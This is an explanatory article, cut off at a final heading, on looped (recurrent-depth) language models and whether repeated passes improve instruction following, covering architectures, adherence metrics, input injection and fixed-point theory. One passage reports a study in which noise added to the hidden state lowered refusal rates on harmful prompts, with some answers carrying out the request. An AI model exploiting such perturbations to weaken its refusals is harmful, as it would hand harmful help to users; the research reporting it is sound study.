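# Looped and Iterative Language Models: Do They Follow Instructions More Reliably Than Single-Pass Models?

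## How looped models work, and what it means to follow an instruction

A looped language model runs some or all of its layers several times on its internal state before it produces each word. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An ordinary transformer is a single-pass model, meaning that it applies each layer once per word. A looped model reuses the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on each pass, so it computes more per word without storing more weights. Researchers also call it a recurrent-depth model. The idea dates from 2018 and for years appeared mainly in small research models. In November 2026 two companies, Thinking Machines and the Chinese lab Z.ai, released looped models three days apart.

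Developers promote looping mainly as a way to improve reasoning and coding, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at following instructions. For example, a company might tell its customer-service assistant to always answer in French, in exactly three sentences, and never name the company. Complying takes no special knowledge, since everything the model needs is in the prompt. Extra passes might help by giving the model more chances to make its planned answer fit the prompt, but they might equally have no effect or make a correct answer wrong.

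### Tokens, layers and loops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and adds a weighted mix of their values to the current token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors at any point in this process are the model's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

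An instruction can affect the output only through attention. When the assistant is partway through its reply, the words "in French" may be many tokens back. They can influence the next word directly or through later tokens whose representations already contain information from them. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each step.

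A loop changes the path through the layers. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, write the basic form in three lines:

h(0) = P(x)

h(r + 1) = F(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

output = G(h(R))

Here x is the input, h(r) is the hidden state after r passes, and R is the number of passes. P stands for any layers that run once at the start, F for the repeated layers, and G for whatever turns the last state into a prediction. If neither P nor G contains unrepeated layers, the whole stack loops. The weights inside F stay the same from pass to pass while the hidden state changes. Some designs add a small set of extra weights for each pass, so that each pass can do something slightly different.

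In the basic form, the input enters once, through P, and every later pass works only on the state from the previous pass. Other designs supply an encoding of the input again at each pass, which is called input injection. If a further pass leaves the state unchanged, the state is a fixed point.

Reusing weights mainly reduces the memory needed to store them. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. The model stores half as many layer weights as a 44-layer model but does about the same amount of computing. It also needs a key-value cache of the same size, because layer 1 receives a different state on the second pass and so produces different keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache memory but made the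 model worse.

This kind of loop repeats layers of the network at a single position in the text. Older recurrent neural networks also reuse their weights, but from one token to the next. Systems that draft and then revise text, and diffusion models that refine a whole passage at once, loop over the words themselves. Many looped models also write out a chain of thought, meaning reasoning in text before the answer, and they run the repeated passes for every token of that reasoning.

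### Effective depth

A model's effective depth is the number of layers applied to each token, counting repeats. If *a* layers run once before the loop, *b* layers run once after it, and the loop's *L* layers run *R* times, the effective depth is *a* + *L* × *R* + *b*. Le and colleagues count only the layers inside the loop, which gives *L* × *R*.

Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released on November 20, 2026, has 24 layers. It runs the middle 12 three times and the other 12 once, so its effective depth is 12 + 12 × 3 = 48, twice the number of layers it stores. Ouro-2.6B, a research model from 2025, has 48 layers and runs the entire stack four times, for an effective depth of 48 × 4 = 192.

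Effective depth counts the steps a model runs in sequence. It does not measure total compute or how much the model has learned to do with each step, so these numbers are not a ranking. Layers differ greatly in width, so 192 narrow layers may take less compute than 48 wide ones, and a layer running for the fourth time may contribute less than a new layer would.

### The main families

The Universal Transformer (2018), by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, is the usual historical starting point. It applied one layer repeatedly, and one version let the number of passes vary by token. After each pass, a small trained function produced a halting probability, and the model stopped processing a token once those probabilities summed past a threshold. Later designs have kept versions of this idea.

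Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, do not specify a number of passes. They define the output by a fixed point, a state h for which F(h, x) = h, and use a numerical solver to find it. In principle, the output depends on the state the solver reaches, not on how many steps it takes. Training needs to store only that final state, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

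Huginn, from Jonas Geiping and colleagues in 2025, is the research model most readily used in later experiments on looping, because its number of passes is adjustable. It has 3.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers run once at the start, four layers form the loop, and two more run once at the end, so 32 passes give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. Unlike in the basic equations, the loop starts from random numbers, and an encoding of the prompt enters again at every pass. During training, the developers drew the number of passes at random so that the model would work at many depths. A user can set the number, or let the model stop looping on a token when two successive passes give nearly the same prediction.

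Later that year, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn's, and reported results that match those of ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the last pass, whereas Ouro's scored the predictions after every pass. Ouro's training also included an exit gate, a component that determines after each pass whether to stop. Raschka points out that the released code computes all four passes before choosing among them, so the gate saves no computation there.

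Zhu and colleagues attribute Ouro's advantage to better handling of knowledge rather than a larger store of it. A model told to answer in French has to apply a rule given in its prompt while doing something else, not recall the rule from its weights. If loops improve the use of information more than its storage, they could plausibly help with instruction-following, though the Ouro result doesn't establish this.

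To make a retrofitted model, developers take a finished single-pass model, make part of it loop, and train it further. In Relaxed Recursive Transformers, for instance, Sangmin Bae and colleagues converted a pretrained model's layers into a shared set and added small corrections for each pass. The largest retrofit so far is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail. Layers 1 to 26 run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once, so the 78 layers yield 106 layer applications.

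Looping the middle of a trained model at first made the values in the hidden state grow with each pass, so the later layers received inputs unlike any they had met in training. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of the new result is written into the state for each token and each pass. After training, the gate let through only part of the first pass's update but all of the second's. To save memory, the second pass reuses the cache entries selected in the first and keeps only a short window of its own, apparently 128 tokens. So the cache sharing that hurt Nanbeige can be made tolerable, at least with this added window.

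The two companies also differ on how to build such a model. Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an existing one. Z.ai chose conversion because looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind single-pass models with the same training budget. These findings are compatible because Nanbeige compared two ways of making a looped model, while Z.ai was comparing looped models with single-pass ones.

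Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a fraction of the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for any one token, or 5.4 billion if parameters are counted each time they are used. The company also released a research version whose number of passes can vary. This version makes it possible to test how the number of passes affects instruction following while holding the weights constant, which is impossible when comparing two separately trained models.

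| Model | Parameters | Layers stored | What repeats | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | all 22 layers, twice | 44 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | 4 layers, adjustable | 132 at 32 passes |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | all 48 layers, four times | 192 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 24 | 12 layers, three times | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 78 | 28 layers, twice | 106 |

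### How capable looped models are now

Inkling 2 Mini is the strongest looped model with a good set of published scores. It resolved 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, more than any other open-weights model below 100 billion parameters. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 20 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Qwen3.8 27B, a non-looped model with about five times as many active parameters, gets the same score. Inkling 2 Mini generates about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B on the index but needs roughly 2.8 times less computing.

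It is still a small model. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap commercial model from OpenAI, scores 28 on the same index. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports 31 for a related model with 594 billion parameters.

GLM-5.4 is far larger, and much less is known about it. Z.ai says it is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters, but the announcement included no benchmark scores for the model itself. The only result for the full model is a chart in the developer documentation, which shows GLM-5.4 beating its predecessor in 51.1% of comparisons, tying in 25.7% and losing in 23.1%. Maier notes that Z.ai gave no task set, sample size or judging method. Outsiders also cannot yet run the loop with more or fewer passes, because Z.ai won't release the weights until it finishes what it calls safety hardening. People could try the model in Z.ai's chat, but Willison (2026),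 in *GLM-5.4*, needed a coding subscription to call it from other software because Z.ai's regular API did not yet offer it.

At least one frontier model may already use looping. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI had not confirmed this as of September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is consistent with either a two-pass loop or a somewhat deeper stack of ordinary layers. Raschka thinks some form of looping is highly likely but credits most of Astra's quality to better training and data. Unless Astra's design is confirmed, its behavior cannot count as evidence for or against looping.

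### Adherence

Adherence is the share of stated instructions or constraints that an output satisfies, whether or not its content is accurate. Suppose a customer asks the French assistant how long the battery lasts. A correct answer in English is accurate but breaks the instruction to reply in French, while three sentences of French with the wrong number of hours still follow the instructions.

The simplest way to measure instruction following is to choose constraints that a program can check. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark that most developers still report, does this with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as word counts and required keywords. For the running example, a program could identify the language, count the sentences and search for the company's name. Even these checks can make mistakes. A sentence counter may treat the full stop in "M. Dupont" as the end of a sentence, and a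 search for the name will miss a reply that makes the company's identity obvious without naming it. For requirements that no simple program can check, such as a consistent tone, some benchmarks have a second language model answer yes-or-no questions about the output.

The score depends heavily on how one combines the results. Suppose the assistant replies in French, leaves out the company's name, and uses four sentences. It has satisfied two of the three constraints, so its adherence is 67%, but under an all-or-nothing rule it scores zero. The all-or-nothing rule is closer to what a business wants, but it gets harder to meet as the number of constraints grows. A model that satisfied each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all three 86% of the time, but would satisfy all of twenty only 36% of the time.

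IFEval is a weak test of this because its prompts contain only 1.54 constraints on average. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the MOSAIC benchmark to test more constraints at once. They paired four writing tasks, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with eight products, and added between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21 to each prompt. They shuffled the order of the constraints to separate the effect of a constraint's position from the effect of its content. The benchmark has 4,000 prompts, with an average of 10.5 constraints each.

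Purpura and colleagues tested five models from different families. Compliance varied with the type of constraint, the number of constraints, and each one's position in the list. Some models complied more often with constraints near the beginning or the end. The researchers also measured how often a model satisfied two given constraints in the same response, and found that some pairs support each other while others conflict. This undercuts the assumption of independence in the calculation above, so a real model with 95% compliance on each constraint could do better or worse than 36% on all twenty.

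The three parts of the running example also make different demands on the model. French has to hold at every token, but once the reply has begun in French, the words already written help keep it in French. "Exactly three sentences" requires the model to fit the content into three sentences and then stop. The ban on the name may not matter for most of the reply and then depend on a single token, for instance when the customer asks who made the phone. Extra passes before each token could plausibly help with one of these constraints and do nothing for another, which is a reason to look at each constraint separately as well as at the average.

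### Answer stability and persistence

Answer stability is whether a model's answer stays the same when something that should not matter changes. For any model, that includes the wording of the prompt, since "reply in French" and "your answer must be in French" should have the same effect. For a looped model, it also includes the number of passes and, in a design like Huginn, the random starting state. An evaluator measures stability by running many variants and counting how often the answers agree. However, an assistant that always replies in English is perfectly stable but fails every request for French. A good test therefore also measures how often the model is right on all variants of a question, which is a stricter standard than being right on one try.

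A model's accuracy across all prompts can be much higher than the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions, puts each one in five wordings, and finds that a model answers 96% of the 500 prompts correctly. If the 20 errors come from four questions that the model cannot do in any wording, it answers the other 96 correctly in every wording, so both figures are 96%. If the errors fall on 20 different questions, the model answers only 80 correctly in every wording, and it gets each of the other 20 right in four wordings out of five. A more settled internal computation might be expected to reduce errors of this second kind.

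Persistence is whether a model still follows an early instruction much later in a conversation or task. To measure it, an evaluator gives the instruction once, at the start, and scores adherence at each later turn. A steady decline after a high first score suggests poor persistence, while a score that is low from the first reply is a problem of adherence.

This standard is the hardest to meet because of the word "never" in the running example. An assistant that keeps the company's name out of 99% of its replies looks nearly perfect on a benchmark that scores one reply at a time. But if its slips are independent, it has about a 61% chance of never naming the company in a 50-reply conversation.

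## Whether the model sees the prompt again at every pass

One argument that looped models should follow instructions better is that they resemble a person who rereads a brief while working on it. If the prompt enters the computation again at every pass, a constraint that dropped out of the planned answer on one pass can return on the next. The instruction that the customer-service assistant must not name the company might enter the computation eight or thirty times before each word.

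The rereading argument applies only to looped models that receive the prompt at every pass, and some don't. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to divide looped models into two groups. Carry loops, such as Ouro, receive the prompt only as their starting state, and each pass computes h(t + 1) = F(h(t)). Re-read loops, such as Huginn, receive an encoding of the prompt, e, at every pass through input injection, so each pass computes h(t + 1) = F(h(t), e). A carry loop may still follow instructions well, but for some other reason.

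Even in a re-read loop, injection adds each token's encoding back only at that token's own position. While the assistant writes the tenth word of its reply, each pass receives the encoding for that position again, not the encoding of the words "in French". The instruction still has to reach that position through attention, as in any transformer. Injection mainly protects the instruction's own tokens, by keeping their hidden states tied to their original encoding however many passes run.

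### A model with one number

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and each pass halves it:

h(t + 1) = 0.5 h(t)

If the prompt is stored in the starting value, ten passes leave 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, of it. Two different prompts, 3 and 5, end up at about 0.003 and 0.005, and further passes push them closer together. Now add the prompt, x, at every pass:

h(t + 1) = 0.5 h(t) + x

The state stops changing when h = 0.5h + x, which gives h = 2x. With x = 3, a start at 0 leads to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on toward 6. A start at 1,000 gives 6.97 after ten passes and 6.001 after twenty. The starting value fades as fast as it does in a carry loop, where it holds the only copy of the prompt. A re-read loop adds the prompt again at every pass, so the shrinking removes errors in the state without erasing the prompt.

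Labovich (2026) proves a much more general version of this result in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. For almost every setting of the weights, a loop without injection has only isolated fixed points, and the weights alone determine where they lie. The prompt can affect only which fixed point the state reaches. As the state converges on a stable fixed point, the effect of a small change in the prompt shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. With injection, the fixed point itself can move smoothly when the prompt changes. In the example above, raising x by 1 moves it by 2.

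### Why a carry loop need not forget

The halving in the example is an assumption, and real carry loops can avoid it. Transformer layers have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to the state instead of replacing it. A loop of the form h(t + 1) = h(t) + g(h(t)) keeps the old state unless g cancels it. Labovich's proof also concerns loops that run until they settle, but Ouro normally runs only four passes, and in its smaller version most tokens have not settled even after six.

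Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, built a carry loop that retains its state by design. They worked with models that choose among a fixed set of answers, and looped the middle layers, G, of ordinary pretrained models with this update:

h(k + 1) = h(k) + (1/K)(G(h(k)) − h(k))

K is the total number of passes. With four passes, each one keeps three quarters of the previous state, so 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of the starting state carries over directly, not counting whatever G preserves. In one test, models had to identify the spatial relation between two objects after reading a story of six to ten statements, although the training stories had at most five. Looping raised the accuracy of one 395-million-parameter model from 70.6% to 85.7%. More passes helped the model combine several statements from its prompt, even though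 the prompt entered only once.

Attention gives a carry loop another way to access the prompt. If the model keeps a separate cache for each pass, every new word can attend to the prompt's keys and values from the first pass, even if those from later passes have degraded.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, traced how a small carry loop uses attention to pass results along. The prompt named a starting entity and a list of relations to follow through an artificial knowledge graph, and the model had to give the final entity. The model computed each intermediate entity at the position of the corresponding relation, advancing one or two positions per pass. A relation near the end of the list therefore had to remain usable for several passes before the model reached it. Training problems had at most 11 steps, but on 14-step problems the researchers could still read the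 entities for steps 12 and 13 from the hidden states, with probabilities of about 0.9. Reliability declined on much longer chains, both in this model and in a re-read loop they also studied. The two models differed in normalization, masking and training as well as injection, so the study can't show which design is more reliable.

A carry loop can evidently retain a prompt for the number of passes it was trained to run, and sometimes longer. Injection should have an advantage mainly when something damages the state or when a model runs for far more passes than it did in training.

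### Recall in mazes and bit strings

Researchers tested both conditions on small image-style networks before developers applied the idea to large language models. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called injection "recall" and justified it with the rereading analogy. They trained looped networks on easy puzzles, then ran them for many more passes on hard ones. The two main puzzles were finding the path through a maze and computing prefix sums, in which the network receives a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

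The networks trained on 32-bit strings and 9 × 9 mazes. With recall, they solved about 97% of 512-bit strings and 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without it, the best result was 11% on the strings and zero on the mazes. These figures include a second change to training, which trained networks to improve partial solutions from any point in the process. In networks with recall, that change barely affected final accuracy on strings but raised maze accuracy from 83% to 97%.

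Bansal and colleagues also damaged the state while networks were solving 13 × 13 mazes. They added random noise, replaced the state with zeros, or, after 50 passes, swapped in the state from a different maze. Networks without recall, which had solved 87% to 95% of the mazes when the state was undamaged, solved none after any of these changes. Networks with recall still solved at least 96%, though they usually needed more passes. When the researchers moved the end of a maze that a network with recall had already solved, the network found the new path within a few passes.

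These recoveries fit the rereading argument. But recall mattered much less in chess, where the best network with it found the right move in 82.7% of puzzles and the best without it in 82.3%. A maze is also unlike a conversation because its input fully determines the answer, and nothing in it competes with anything else. Labovich later tested single-layer looped transformers on sudoku, chess and prefix sums. On the harder problems in each task, the best model with recall beat the best without it. However, recall alone did not guarantee a stable loop, and some models with it failed completely at high learning rates.

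### Adding noise to eight language models

Olszowiec and colleagues extended the damage test to language models, examining eight models from four families, with between 1.3 and 3.5 billion parameters. The five carry loops were two sizes of Ouro, a reasoning-tuned "Thinking" version of each, and LoopUS, a retrofit of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The three re-read loops were Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, which is a retrofit of another pretrained model and belongs to the same family as Huginn.

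They ran five tests on every model, reading the hidden states, attention weights and predictions directly after each pass. The tests checked whether the states settle, on which pass the next token becomes final, which pass predicts best, whether attention heads change their role, and whether the model recovers from noise. The first four used up to 300 prompts from each of several collections, covering mathematics, arithmetic, harmful and harmless requests, and questions about short passages.

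For the noise test, the researchers took 100 prompts from each of seven sets, which included harmful requests, real user conversations, trivia and exam questions. They generated one answer to each prompt without noise and three more at each noise level. The noise was random numbers added to the loop's starting state and scaled to the size of that state. It ranged from a quarter to twelve times the state's size for carry loops, and from four to fifty times for re-read loops. The models always picked the most likely next token, so only the noise could change an answer.

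The loops that re-read the prompt produced broken text, fluent relevant answers and refusals at about the same rates as without noise, even when the noise was fifty times the state's size. The wording did change. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the similarity between answers with and without noise ranged from 0.39 for Parcae to 0.77 for Rec-OLMo.

Ouro's answers kept their quality with noise up to the size of the state, and LoopUS's with noise up to half that size. At twice the state's size, the Ouro models still wrote mostly fluent text, but their refusals became unreliable. Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on the safety prompts fell from 73% to 25% and Ouro-2.6B's from 66% to 57%, while both Thinking versions refused more often. Among 73 Ouro-1.4B answers in which a refusal had disappeared, the researchers found that only 12 did what the harmful request asked, while 24 answered a harmless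 misreading of it and 25 began to reason without reaching a conclusion. Much of the lost refusal behavior therefore seems to come from the noise garbling the request rather than disabling the model's safety training.

At four times the state's size, every carry loop produced either broken text or fluent text unrelated to the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia" because the models could often still produce language but no longer had the prompt.

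Much of the difference could be predicted from how the models were trained. In training, each re-read loop started from random numbers, ran for a random number of passes, and still had to make the right prediction, so any start that led to a different answer reduced its accuracy. Adding noise to the starting state gives such a model another random start, though a much larger one than usual. The carry loops always started from the prompt, so they were never trained to recover from a bad start, and they had no second copy of the prompt to recover from.

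The number of passes and the smoothing of updates explain the result less well. Parcae ran only 8 passes and was as robust as the other re-read loops. LoopUS ran up to 20 and has a gate that smooths its updates, yet it was as fragile as Ouro. But all three re-read loops combined injection with random starts and random numbers of passes, so the experiment cannot show how much each feature contributed.

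The study also added noise to the prompt itself in carry loops, but to random numbers unrelated to the prompt in re-read loops. A closer match would add noise to e, the encoding that a re-read loop receives at every pass, and that might well make a re-read loop lose the prompt too. The result also doesn't show that carry loops do worse than ordinary single-pass models, which receive the prompt only once as well, because the study didn't include any.

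The noise test has two further limits. The re-read loops refused only 1% to 7% of the safety prompts even without noise, so their refusal rate had little room to fall. The paper also describes the noise inconsistently. The main text places it only at the last position of the prompt, while the formal definition places it at every prompt position. This difference matters for the attention objection. If the noise covered the whole prompt, the collapse of the carry loops is unsurprising, because attention had no intact positions to draw on. If it covered only the last token, the carry loops collapsed even though attention could still draw on the rest of the prompt.

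This result shows robustness to meaningless random noise, which differs from the interference a model faces in a long task. Fifty turns of conversation contain plausible sentences, some of which conflict with the original instruction, and a loop that re-reads the prompt injects those sentences along with the instruction at every pass. The loop also restarts for every token, so errors in its starting state do not build up over the conversation.

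### Training with and without injection

The most direct evidence on whether injection helps ordinary use comes from training the same model with and without it. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for two layouts in the first part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. One layout looped the middle layers, as Huginn does, and the other looped the whole stack, as Ouro does. Every model stored 730 million parameters and trained on 336 billion tokens. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from adding injection.

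| Benchmark | Task | Middle layers looped | Whole stack looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-CoT | Reasoning, with worked examples in the prompt | +6.6 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Code that meets a written specification | +5.5 | +2.4 |
| MBPP+ | Code that meets a written specification | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage | +1.4 | +0.9 |
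| GSM8K | School mathematics | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | −3.6 | −1.6 |

Scores on three other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense, changed by less than one point. The gains are largest where the answer has to match something in the prompt, as expected from the rereading argument. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that mathematics suffers because the state needs to move away from the input as intermediate results accumulate, and injection keeps pulling it back.

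The pattern is encouraging for instruction following, but the evidence is indirect. None of the benchmarks measures how many stated constraints an output satisfies, and a program can fail its tests for reasons unrelated to a neglected specification. The gain on MMLU also doesn't fit the argument especially well, because exam questions are short and draw mainly on knowledge in the weights. The differences are modest in absolute terms, since the 5.5-point gain on HumanEval+ amounts to solving nine more of its 164 problems. The researchers have not yet repeated the training with different random seeds.

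The same study tested random starts separately. Compared with starting from the encoded prompt, they raised two of the ten scores by more than a point and lowered four by more than a point. So random starts, which probably account for much of the noise resistance, do not consistently improve ordinary accuracy.

Other teams disagree about whether a loop needs injection. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026), a small four-pass model failed to train without it. Adding the encoded prompt to the state fixed this and worked almost as well as a learned combination of the two. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), injection made training worse. Four versions with it had a training loss, or prediction error, of about 1.90, against 1.78 without it. Those versions started from a blank or random state and injected raw token embeddings instead of an encoding from earlier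 layers, so the result may reflect those choices more than injection in general. Not every loop needs injection, since Ouro trained successfully on trillions of tokens without it.

*Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that injection made a model worse, but this is weak evidence about the effect of repeating the prompt. Diffusion language models fill in masked words, and the injection in that experiment added random noise to the placeholder for a masked word instead of supplying the prompt again.

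How a model combines the prompt with its state could matter too. Most schemes add them, so the state can cancel the input. Suppose the injected input is the vector (1, 0) and the state from the previous pass is (−0.8, 0.5). Their sum is (0.2, 0.5), which contains only a fifth of the input's strength. If the state were (0.8, 0.5), the input would be almost doubled. The second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes orthogonal injection, which removes the part of the state parallel to the input before adding the two. In both examples the sum becomes (1, 0.5), so the input has the same strength on every pass.

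In models of 100 million parameters, the researchers compared orthogonal injection with the injection schemes of deep equilibrium models, Huginn and Parcae. At larger sizes, they compared it with the stronger of these. Orthogonal injection reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 0.3% to 1.4% relative to Parcae's scheme, the strongest alternative. At 1.6 billion parameters, it averaged 59.26% on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, compared with 59.22% for Parcae's scheme. It scored lower on school mathematics and on the coding test MBPP+, where it solved 27.8% of the problems and Parcae's scheme solved 30.9%. Delivering the prompt at a constant strength evidently does little by itself to make a model's code meet its specification.

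### Supplying the prompt and using it

A loop can receive the prompt at every pass and still make little use of the relevant part. Olszowiec and colleagues gave their models passages that stated the answer to a question, then measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to that answer. On the first pass, no model gave the answer more attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly over the prompt. Parcae and Rec-OLMo, both re-read loops, stayed near that even level on every pass. Huginn climbed gradually to about twice the even level, and Ouro-1.4B, a carry loop, reached the same level within two further passes. The measurement covers only the last layer of each loop, and attention is an imperfect sign of use, but the results don't support the idea that re-read loops pay more attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

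Liang and colleagues found that a looped model can ignore information supplied at every pass if its hidden state indicates that the information has already been used. In their re-read loop, the hidden state of each relation in the list indicated whether the model had already applied it. They took a relation that was due to be applied and replaced its state with one from after its use, without changing the input. The model skipped the relation, even though injection still supplied it at every pass, and accuracy at that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding back the difference between the "unused" and "used" states restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The customer-service assistant would fail similarly if it received "never name the company" at every pass but its hidden state indicated that the instruction had already been dealt with.

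## Fixed points and stable answers

Another reason to expect looped models to be reliable is that their hidden state may settle. Once further passes leave the state unchanged, running the loop longer cannot change the next token. But a settled loop can still give inconsistent answers when an instruction is reworded, because each wording is a different prompt and can lead the loop to settle in a different state. The customer-service assistant might therefore reply in French under one wording of the company's instruction but not under another.

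### Solving for the fixed point

Deep equilibrium models take the idea of settling furthest, because the fixed point is their output. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, wrote the condition as

z* = f(z*, x)

where x is the encoded prompt, f is the repeated block of layers, and z* is the fixed point. Since f always takes x as well as the state, these models are re-read loops.

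The simplest way to find z* is to keep applying f. A faster way is to subtract the state from both sides and look for a root, a value of z at which

g(z, x) = f(z, x) − z = 0

Newton's method measures how fast g changes as z changes, then jumps to the point where g would reach zero if that rate held. For the earlier one-number loop, f(z, x) = 0.5z + x with x = 3, g(z) = 3 − 0.5z. At z = 0, g equals 3 and falls by 0.5 for each unit of z, so Newton's method jumps straight to the fixed point, 6. Ten passes of the loop from 0 reach 5.994.

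Real layers are not linear, so a solver needs several steps. The state contains thousands of numbers per token, so the rate of change becomes a large matrix, the Jacobian J, which records how each number in the state affects each number after the next pass. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which approximates the inverse matrix that Newton's method needs, with less computation than calculating it exactly. Many later models use Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states into a better guess. The solver stops when another pass would change the state by less than a set tolerance, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. If it reaches the maximum first, the model still produces an answer, but from a state that may be far from a fixed point.

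### Training by implicit differentiation

To train a model, developers need to know how a small change in each weight would change the loss. For an ordinary loop, they trace the effect backward through every pass. Implicit differentiation needs only the fixed point. Let θ be a weight. It affects z* directly, because f uses it, and also indirectly, because z* appears on both sides of the equation. Differentiating both sides gives

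dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ

Moving the J term to the left, with I as the identity matrix, gives

(I − J) · dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ

and therefore

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

Multiplying by the effect of z* on the loss, ℓ, gives the gradient that training uses:

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) · (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

The one-number loop shows what the factor (I − J)⁻¹ does. The loop is f = az + x, where a is the weight, again with a = 0.5 and x = 3. Here J is just a, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The direct effect of a on one pass is z*, which is 6. The product is 12, so raising a by 0.01 should raise the fixed point by about 0.12, and it does rise from 6 to about 6.12. The direct effect doubles because the weight acts on every pass. The last pass contributes its full effect, the one before it half, the one before that a quarter, and so on, and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

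Developers avoid inverting such a large matrix by either solving u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z* for u, which is itself a fixed-point problem, or keeping only the first few terms of the series I + J + J² + …. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) keeps only the first term. Compared with that, the full calculation lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 in a language model with 60 million parameters, while each training step took 2.7 times as long and used 4.8 times as much memory.

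### What contraction guarantees

Writing down z* = f(z*, x) does not ensure that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that repeated passes will reach it. A condition called contraction ensures all three. The function f is a contraction if there is a number Lz below 1 such that, for the same prompt x and any two states z and z′,

|f(z, x) − f(z′, x)| ≤ Lz |z − z′|

In words, every pass reduces the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion. There can't be two fixed points, because a pass would leave both in place and the distance between them wouldn't shrink. The Banach fixed-point theorem adds that a fixed point exists and that repeated passes converge to it from any starting state. After n passes, the remaining distance to it is at most Lzⁿ times the original distance. With Lz = 0.5, ten passes leave at most 0.1% of the original distance, while Lz = 0.9 requires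 66 passes for the same guarantee.

If a loop like Huginn's, which starts from random numbers, were contracting, the starting numbers would stop mattering after enough passes. But most designers do not enforce contraction, because a strongly contracting loop can compute less. Training also tends to make loops less contracting. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) describes equilibrium models that needed more than three times as many solver steps at the end of training as at the start. Penalizing the size of J made the models two to three times faster.

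A fixed point can exist even where f is not a contraction, with repeated passes circling it or moving away. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, deal with circling by damping, which mixes each new state with the old one:

new state = η f(z, x) + (1 − η) z

Suppose each pass near the fixed point multiplies the error by −1.2, so the state overshoots by a little more every time. With η = 0.5, the multiplier becomes 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1, and the error almost vanishes within a few passes. The fixed point does not move, because at z* the previous state and the new output both equal z*, and so does their average.

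### Why a settled state can still be sensitive to wording

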